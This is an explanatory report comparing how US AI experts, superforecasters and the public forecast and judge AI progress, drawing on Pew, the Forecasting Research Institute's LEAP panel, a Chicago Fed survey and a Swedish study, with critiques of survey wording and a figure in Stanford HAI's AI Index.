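# Gaps between expert and public beliefs about AI progress, and the comparison with the pandemic warnings of early 2020

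## What do AI experts and the public disagree about?

In the United States, experts on artificial intelligence (AI) are far more hopeful about the technology than other adults are, and they mostly forecast faster progress. Most of the public thinks AI is developing too fast. The gap matters because some people in the AI industry liken the present to February 2020, when only a few people saw a pandemic coming.

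That argument is mainly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) and the companies that build it. But pollsters usually ask about "AI" without specifying a type, and respondents have many different things in mind when they answer. When the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a user's behalf.

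### Four beliefs that are easy to run together

Self-driving trucks illustrate several separate questions about AI. One is when an AI system will be able to drive a loaded truck from Texas to Minnesota with nobody in the cab. This is a question about capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. How much American freight such trucks will carry by 2035 is a question about adoption, which depends on insurers, state legislatures and the price of new trucks as well as on the software. A person can expect the capability within a year and the adoption within twenty. Two further questions are whether driverless freight would be good, given cheaper goods and perhaps fewer crashes but also the effect on drivers' wages, and whether the technology is developing too fast now.

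These beliefs influence each other. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. But none of the four beliefs settles the others, and they differ in what could prove them wrong. A forecast of capability or adoption can be checked when its date arrives. Judgments that AI is "good" or moving "too fast" depend partly on what a person values, who bears the risks, and whom that person trusts to manage them. So knowing how AI models work is a decent reason for others to believe someone about capability. It is a weaker reason to believe them about adoption, which depends largely on how firms and governments behave, and not much of a reason to believe them about how fast a society ought to change.

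### Who the groups are, and two measures

An expert is anyone whom the people running a given survey consider knowledgeable about AI, which might mean conference speakers in one survey and economists in another. An insider works for a company that builds frontier AI. Most of the experts whom surveys reach are not insiders, so surveys of experts can't tell us what people inside OpenAI or Anthropic think. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments, where organisers collect probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known. They don't necessarily know much about AI.

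Nearly all of this polling of the public covers Americans, who are pessimistic about AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 59% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, also included in the report, 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, one of the highest shares among the countries surveyed. Clear majorities in Nigeria, Japan and India expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates.

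A group's median forecast is the one in the middle, with half of the group below it and half above. If five people guess that AI will assist 5, 8, 10, 20 and 90 per cent of working hours in some future year, the median is 10 per cent, while the average is about 27 per cent because of the one very high guess. Forecasting researchers like medians because a few extreme answers have little effect on them, but a median also hides how widely a group disagrees.

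METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. A long time horizon is only indirect evidence of adoption, because it does not show that any company uses the model.

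### The Pew comparison of 2024

The most detailed comparison of attitudes is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, April 2025), for which Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and they answered between 12 and 18 August 2024. The experts answered between 14 August and 31 October 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the experts were people based in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 and who said their work or research related to AI. The researchers then interviewed 30 of them at length.

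The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, except for those on personal relationships, which Stanford HAI took from the same surveys.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States overall | 56% | 17% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
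| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on school education | 61% | 24% |
| Positive effect on personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Positive effect on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Fewer jobs in the United States | 39% | 64% |
| More jobs in the United States | 19% | 5% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

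Nearly all of these rows concern whether the results will be good, and none is a forecast of how fast capability will grow. The 50-point gap on jobs, probably the study's most quoted number, is a difference in how people rate the effect on working life. Experts and the public could differ this much even if they agreed exactly on what AI models will be able to do in 2044.

The makeup of the expert sample might explain part of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the sample was male. An even split would have produced roughly 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Employment in business explains even less. Experts at private companies were somewhat more positive than those at colleges and universities (63% against 55%), but even the university figure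 is more than three times the public's. The public was also less sure, with 16% of adults unable to say what AI's effect on the country would be, against 6% of experts. Excluding people who were unsure from both groups barely changes the gap, which becomes about 60% against 20%.

Experts and the public are both pessimistic about AI's effect on elections and news. Among experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections and 56% expected it to harm the news, compared with 50% and 51% of the public. Both groups also wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short, according to the summary of Pew Research Center's *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence*. This is some evidence that the experts were not optimistic about everything in their field.

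This comparison has two limits. The fieldwork is two years old, from a time when far fewer Americans had tried a chatbot. Also, probably only a small share of these experts are insiders at frontier companies. Pew reports its results by broad sector, with no separate figure for those companies, and "a private company" could be a hospital software firm or a bank. A sample of conference authors also misses the many engineers who build AI models but never publish.

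### Where the public expects more from AI than experts do

It would be natural to guess that the public is gloomy because it underrates the technology. Some of the Pew answers fit that guess, such as the 17% of adults, against 74% of experts, who thought AI very or extremely likely to make humans more productive. Others point the opposite way. On whether AI will come to think on its own within 20 years, Pew Research Center found 40% of adults expecting it, while about half of the experts called it unlikely. (Thinking on its own is a vague notion, and not something anyone could test, so this is weak evidence about forecasts of capability. Still, it is hard to square with a public that regards AI as a toy.)

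The questions about particular occupations are more informative. Experts and the public were equally likely to expect fewer jobs for cashiers (73% of each), and almost equally likely to expect fewer for journalists. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and one expert whom Pew interviewed guessed that truck drivers would be gone in 10 or 20 years. Experts were also more pessimistic about lawyers' jobs (38% against 23%), but less pessimistic about teachers' (31% against 43%). The public was more pessimistic about the total number of jobs. Most of the public expected losses, while a third of the experts thought AI would make little difference. Most likely, the groups disagree less about which jobs AI can take over than about whether the economy will produce others to replace them. Skill at building models is of limited help with that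 second question, because it is about economics.

Stanford HAI concludes from the Pew data that experts and the public disagree on nearly everything about AI's future except elections and personal relationships. This overstates the disagreement, because the two groups also gave similar answers about the risk to cashiers' and journalists' jobs.

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that 36% of the public thought people were making too little of AI and only 21% thought they were making too much of it. She also described a mistake by the experts. Nearly 80% of them believed that people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults reported doing so. Some of the gap may exist because people don't notice the AI inside a navigation app or a search page, as both Yam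 and Stanford HAI point out. But when Pew asked adults again in February 2026, the share had only reached 36%. The experts seem to have been generalising about current adoption from their own surroundings.

### Attitudes in 2026

Newer polls have surveyed only the public, so they update only one side of the comparison. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024 under a slightly different wording. People have not become more positive about AI as use has grown. In the same survey, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect harm to society (48%, against 37% of those over 50), even though ChatGPT use is about twice as common among adults under 50 as among older adults. In late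 June, a separate Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost exactly the same as a year earlier.

In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues report, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, with 16% unsure. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked a similar question of 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, adds that 27% thought the pace about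 right. By then, leaders of frontier companies had themselves begun to call for a slowdown, but the share of the public calling the pace too fast was about the same as in February. The two polls differ too much in wording and answer options for the one-point difference to show a trend.

People can want AI to develop more slowly without wanting it to stop. In mid-September, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI, and faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Some respondents presumably hold all of these views, which are in tension but don't contradict each other, because a person can want everyone to slow down but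 not want to do so alone.

The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, published in October 2026, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Pew's positive figure from February was only 16%, but Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, and 44% of respondents chose one of these, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad. Pew also asked about the next 20 years, and ABC about AI in general. Americans in the ABC poll split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

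Support for caution also rises when a question offers only two options. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage the risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported similar views in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank: 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI models could do much less in 2023 than in 2026, so the preference for slower development can't be a reaction to any particular level of capability.

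Distrust is a more plausible source of it. In Pew's February survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Labow also reports that 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. With a Republican president opposed to slowing AI down, a difference in whom they trust to oversee it would be enough to produce a gap like that. It seems unlikely that Democrats expect much faster technical progress than Republicans do.

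### Expecting slow progress and still wanting less of it

When people say AI is advancing "too fast," they mean faster than they would like, so they may still expect slower progress than experts do. A paralegal might think that AI models will be able to do most of her work in 15 years, while the median expert in a survey says eight (both numbers are invented). She may still tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly, because she has more than 15 years left until retirement, or because she doubts that the courts will have sensible rules by then. If she came to believe the experts' forecast, she would probably want a slowdown even more.

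People can also share a forecast but react to it differently. In the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, compared AI to a ball that "progresses fast on its own" once it is rolling. She expected it to keep progressing but said the speed didn't really bother her. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and his top concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. Judging by these quotes, the two could make the same forecast and differ in how they feel about it.

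The paralegal can't be a rare case. If the public's median forecast is lower than the experts' median, at least half of the public expects less than the median expert does. If 64% of the public also thinks the pace is too fast, at least 14% of adults must hold both beliefs, because 50 and 64 add up to 114. If the beliefs were unrelated, the share would be about 32%. The public's median does seem to be lower on most questions. Stanford HAI reports that the public expected slower progress in most cases where its forecasts differed from the experts' in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the US public by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP and AP-NORC surveyed different people, so the 14% is a rough minimum, not a measurement.

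## How much slower is the AI progress that the public expects?

On most questions put to both groups, the American public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The delay ranges from less than a year to about seven years, depending on the question, and the experts often disagree with each other by more than that. Nearly all of the evidence comes from LEAP, so these findings depend heavily on who answers its questions.

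### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built the LEAP survey. The institute defined experts as people a policymaker might consult about AI, and looked for heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, think-tank researchers, and people working at well-funded AI companies. In the first three waves, which began in June 2025, 339 experts completed at least one survey. The largest group was the 119 policy researchers, and 20 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

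About 4,000 experts were on the institute's four lists, and the 280 who took part may differ from the rest. For example, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. The results hardly changed when the institute gave these respondents less weight to correct for this.

The public sample is more unusual. The institute used an online platform, CloudResearch Connect, to invite about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older Republicans, but it can't do much about the sample being mostly people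 who will finish long forecasting studies for about $14 an hour.

Pew's surveys offer a rough check on how typical LEAP's public participants are. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public expected a positive impact. On a similar question in Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of experts and 17% of the public did. The expert figures nearly match, but the share of the public expecting a positive impact was more than twice as large in LEAP as in Pew. Different answer options could explain some of this gap but probably not all of it, and LEAP's public may well be friendlier to AI than Americans in general.

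LEAP respondents also get more help than people who answer an ordinary poll. Each question comes with background information and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. All respondents can win prizes for accuracy, and the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Engaged members of the public who have just read the same information as the experts should give answers closer to the experts' than a random sample of Americans would, so LEAP probably understates the gap.

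Careless answers from members of the public are a poor explanation for the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. However, this check only compares engaged participants with each other.

### The forecasts from 2025

The institute compared the two groups' medians on the 68 forecasts for which "more progress" has a clear meaning, according to Stanford HAI. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them (about 48) and more in 21% (about 14). In the other 9% (about 6), the difference was not statistically significant. The 68 forecasts are not independent, because the institute asked only 18 questions, many of them for several dates. Someone who doubts that AI will assist much work in 2027 will usually doubt it for 2030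 too.

The main pairs of forecasts are these:

| Forecast | Year | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| US adults using AI for companionship every day | 2040 | 20% | 30% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 15% | 25% |
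| Average chance that AI matters at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 2040 | 22% | 32% |

All of these are medians except the last row. Only the first row is purely about capability. Most of the others are about adoption.

Stanford HAI notes that the public expected more than the experts did on two items. One was the share of US electricity that AI will consume. This is an odd measure of progress because it is a drawback of AI, and Americans who oppose data centres have good reason to expect it to be high. The other was the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems that a mathematical institute listed in 2000, and people have solved only one since.

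The second answer fits badly with the public's forecast for FrontierMath, because a Millennium Prize Problem is far harder than FrontierMath's problems, which might take a doctoral student several days. Many respondents may not have understood this difference in difficulty, which would also fit Pew's finding that many Americans expect AI to think on its own within 20 years. The public may be less consistent than experts, as well as more cautious.

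Superforecasters also often expected less progress than the experts did, so a lower forecast is not in itself a sign of ignorance. Their medians were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of the forecasts, and in most of the rest they predicted less progress. They expected driverless cars to make 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, below the public's 12%.

### Turning percentages into years

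A gap between 10% and 18% can be roughly converted into how far behind the public's expectations are in time if one assumes that the quantity grows by the same percentage every year.

Generative AI assisted about 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024. If that share grows at a constant percentage rate to the 10% that the public expects at the end of 2030, and then continues at that rate, it will reach the experts' 18% around the start of 2035, about four years later than the experts expect. However, the institute had shown respondents an older estimate of 2%, and starting from that figure the delay is only a little over two years.

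For driverless rides, the delay is under a year. They made up 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so even the public's forecast of 12% has them growing more than fortyfold in about six years. Growth that fast would soon take them from 12% to 20%. For AI companionship, the delay is about six years. The experts expected daily use to reach 15% of adults in 2030 and 30% in 2040, so their forecasts pass the public's figure for 2040 around 2034 or 2035.

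These delays are approximate. Adoption tends to slow as a technology spreads, which would lengthen the delays for work hours and rides. Still, a forecast that is 40% lower can mean a delay of several months or several years, depending on how fast the forecast quantity is growing.

### One expert against one member of the public

Murphy and colleagues also compare individuals, reporting that a randomly chosen expert is "16% more likely" than a randomly chosen member of the public to predict faster progress than one would expect by chance. The 16% refers to this likelihood, not to how much faster experts expect progress to be.

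Suppose someone draws one person from each group at random, notes who forecast more progress, and does this 100 times. If the groups held identical views, the expert would come out ahead about 50 times. To measure how far groups differ, Murphy and colleagues use a statistic called Cliff's δ:

δ = P(the expert forecasts more) − P(the member of the public forecasts more)

Ignoring ties, the two probabilities add up to 1. So if the 16% is a δ of 0.16, as seems likely, the expert expects more progress 58 times out of 100 and the member of the public 42 times. Reading the phrase literally, as 16% more than an even chance, also gives 58. This is an average over many forecasts, including those on which the public expected more.

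A split of 58 to 42 is fairly close to even. Individual forecasts overlap this much, even though the medians differ by almost a factor of two, because opinion within each group varies widely. On work hours, a quarter of the experts forecast 9% or less for 2030 and another quarter forecast 30% or more. At least a quarter of the experts therefore expected less than the median member of the public did. The difference between the groups is still statistically significant (p < 0.001 for work hours), but with more than a thousand public respondents, even a modest difference would be.

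So you can infer rather little about what a particular person expects from the fact that they are an expert. Knowing what kind of expert they are didn't help much either, because the differences between computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry were small.

### Two mistakes in the AI Index

A chapter highlight in Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 greatly overstates this gap. It says that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The correct expert figure is 18%, which appears in both Murphy and colleagues' paper and the main text of the same AI Index chapter. (The main text has its own error, since it says the median rises from 18% in 2027 to 18% in 2030.) Someone probably confused "eighteen" with "eighty". The mistake matters because people quote highlights, and it turns a gap of less than a factor of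 two into a factor of eight. It also misrepresents LEAP's experts, whose forecasts are mostly moderate.

When the public and experts diverge, the public expects slower progress about 77% of the time. The same chapter of the AI Index slightly understates this figure as 71%, which is the share among all 68 forecasts, including those with no significant difference between the two groups.

### The dispute over "slow", "moderate" and "rapid"

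LEAP's most quotable question had a more serious problem. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, ranging from a "slow" one in which AI is a useful assistant to a "rapid" one in which it writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The paper's first version, from November 2025, reported that experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

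But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality, not what chance each scenario had. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked out why it matters.

For example, a panelist might think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. On average, she expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90 plus 0.8 × 10). The institute scores forecasts by their squared error, so 26% is her best answer. If it scored them by their absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the most likely vote. Nobody can work out her 20% from her answer without knowing how she expects the other panelists to vote in each case.

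Some respondents may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. At least one superforecaster later said that he had. titotal suspects that many others did too, and thinks the public was especially unlikely to have read it correctly.

The institute corrected the text later that month, and it now gives the average expert's forecast of how the panel will vote. The institute also defended the design. A vote can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid", so forecasts of the vote can be scored. And a panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say. These are good reasons to include the question, but they don't make the answer a probability. titotal proposed asking first for each person's own probabilities and then for a forecast of the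 panel's vote, which would have met both aims.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, which the correction doesn't address. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option that matched their view, and labeling an ambitious scenario "slow" may have slightly shifted what all panelists considered normal.

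This weakens the comparison with the public only slightly, since it concerns one question out of 18 and the pattern holds without it. But the 23% and the 28% can't be used as the experts' probabilities of fast and slow progress. The institute seems to have learned from this. In spring 2026 it again tied a question to the panel's verdict, this time on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it explicitly asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80%.

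### What changed in 2026

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives the most direct measure of the gap, in years. The institute asked when an AI model would first have an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Experts, superforecasters and the public almost agreed about the near future. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still running. Having a recent figure to start from probably helped all three groups give similar answers for a date eight months away. It helped less with dates several years away, for which respondents had to decide for themselves whether the growth would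 continue.

The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 to 3 hours by December is a doubling in about eight months, and going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half more doublings. Yet the public's medians allow at least ten years for that second rise, which implies a doubling time of seven years or more. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, and the superforecasters' medians imply one of between 10 and 20 months. All three groups seem to have expected progress to slow sharply, the public most of all. However, the medians for the two questions may come from different people, and many respondents may never have compared their two answers.

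In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. Respondents spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for people who answered both times:

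| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are the same people, so a change in who was answering can't explain the shift. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Superforecasters had been about midway between the other two groups and were now much closer to the experts. The public's average hardly moved, despite nine months of new AI models. The overall shift was modest. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

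The next wave was about harm, and the public again expected less to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. In Pew's 2024 surveys, by contrast, a larger share of the public than of the experts expected AI to cause major harm to humans. The samples and the questions both differ. The phrase "major harm to humans" can lead people to imagine a disaster for the species. A failure in one power grid or hospital network could kill 50 people at some point in 25 years, so people who read LEAP's definition closely would give a high probability. Seen this way, LEAP's public expects AI to make less of a difference than the experts do, for good or ill.

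Wave 10, from June and July 2026, offers some further support. The institute asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, and the difference between the two shows how much people think AI's speed matters. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public and superforecasters also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay almost the same in either scenario.

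### Sweden, and a case where the public is not slower

LEAP's public sample is American and unusually engaged. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a more ordinary sample, drawn at random from adults in Sweden. Of the 4,046 people invited, online and then on paper, 1,026 answered between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would bring about a given development and, if so, when.

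| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

The median Swede thought that AI would never do every job as well as a person. No one asked experts the same question, but Fors Connolly and colleagues compare the Swedish result with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, and a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. These dates are 69 years apart even though the questions are similar, so it is nearly impossible to say how many years separate the Swedish public from researchers. The Swedish question is closer to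 the one about occupations, where researchers also expected slow progress.

The yes-or-no format probably inflated the "never" column too. Someone who sees a 40% chance of full automation has to answer that it won't happen, and is then counted under "never". The response rate of about 25% is another reason for caution, because people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

The Swedish data do show clearly how divided a public can be. Most people answered "never", but about one in eight expected AI to match humans at every job by 2034, much earlier than the researchers forecast on either wording. The Swedish answers also contain an inconsistency like the one in LEAP's maths forecasts. More Swedes expected machines to become superintelligent and escape human control (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28%). Perhaps some were thinking of jobs that need a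 human touch, which even a superintelligent machine would lack.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about when an AI system will have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from its own point of view. The public did not expect this later than researchers did. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and the median probability for 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. However, the public gave a higher median chance that AI will never have such experience (25%, against 10% for researchers). Nobody can test for subjective experience, so these answers provide little direct evidence about how fast people expect technical progress to be.

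The public and the researchers disagreed about what AI can do without feeling anything. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. People who believe that a good judge has to be able to feel will expect AI judges only once machines can feel, so researchers who don't believe this can expect them much sooner. This could be one reason the public forecasts slower progress in capability, though Dreksler and colleagues did not test the link.

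Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. The two groups gave nearly the same dates for when such systems will exist, so different forecasts can't explain this disagreement.

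## Do people inside AI companies expect faster progress than other experts?

In surveys, people in the AI industry forecast much the same progress as economists and academics. This gives little support to the common claim that the closer people are to building AI, the faster they expect it to improve. The heads of frontier companies predict far faster progress than surveyed experts. But surveys have reached at most a few dozen insiders, so nobody really knows what the typical employee of a frontier company expects.

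### Four kinds of expert with similar forecasts

LEAP's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each of the six pairs of groups on the same 68 forecasts it used to compare experts with the public. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold, about 20 would do so by chance if all four groups held the same views. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real disagreement, because the same people answered related questions, and a chance difference on one question tends to recur on related ones.

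LEAP could have missed a real difference, but probably not one as large as the split between experts and the public, which was about 58 to 42. A rough calculation suggests that if industry staff had differed that much from each of the other three groups, about 100 of the 408 comparisons would have been significant. So working in the AI industry, broadly defined, probably affects people's forecasts less than being an expert does.

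Experts disagree mostly with others in their own field. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts saw more than an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance below 30%.

### Few of the industry respondents are insiders

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked at one of the five leading AI companies, and one of the five, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. Another 21 had contributed to a leading language model, or worked for a major model developer or one of the 30 best-funded AI companies, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The institute found the remaining 35 mostly through published research and referrals. The median industry respondent had 9,100 citations, about four times as many as the median economist, so this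 group is probably more senior and more academic than the typical engineer at a frontier company.

Grouping employees of the leading AI companies with the rest of the industry can hide a real difference. Suppose employees of the five leading companies forecast more progress than outside experts 70 times out of 100, while the other 56 industry respondents are no different from outside experts. The whole industry group would then forecast more progress only about 55 times out of 100, a difference that could easily go undetected in LEAP.

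### The Chicago Fed survey

Karger and colleagues' paper, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, reports a second survey by some of the same researchers. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. For most results, the paper combines the company employees and the policy researchers into one group of "AI experts".

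As in LEAP, respondents gave figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses all freelance software engineers. The averages were close:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
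|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (company employees and policy researchers) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| US public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public, the group furthest from the work, gave rapid progress the highest chance. This may only reflect uncertainty, because a person with no idea would give each scenario a one-third chance, and the public's averages are the closest to an even split. The question asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so the figures also have some of the same problems as LEAP's and are more reliable for comparing groups than as probabilities.

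Answers varied much more within each group than between groups. The group averages for slow progress ranged from 38% to 45%, while the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 16.5% to 60%.

LEAP asked about the same scenarios in February 2026. According to Karger and colleagues, the median chance of rapid progress was 23% among industry and policy respondents, 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. The computer scientists' lower estimate suggests that technical knowledge of AI does not lead people to expect rapid progress.

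### Similar odds of rapid progress, different consequences

The groups differ more about what rapid progress would do. The Chicago Fed survey asked respondents to forecast annual growth in US economic output in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. The median economist said 3.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%, and a quarter of the AI experts said 10% or more. In LEAP, the medians were 4% for economists, 5.5% for computer scientists and 6% for industry and policy respondents. People who know more about AI seem to expect larger effects from it, though combining industry and policy respondents may hide differences between company employees and policy researchers.

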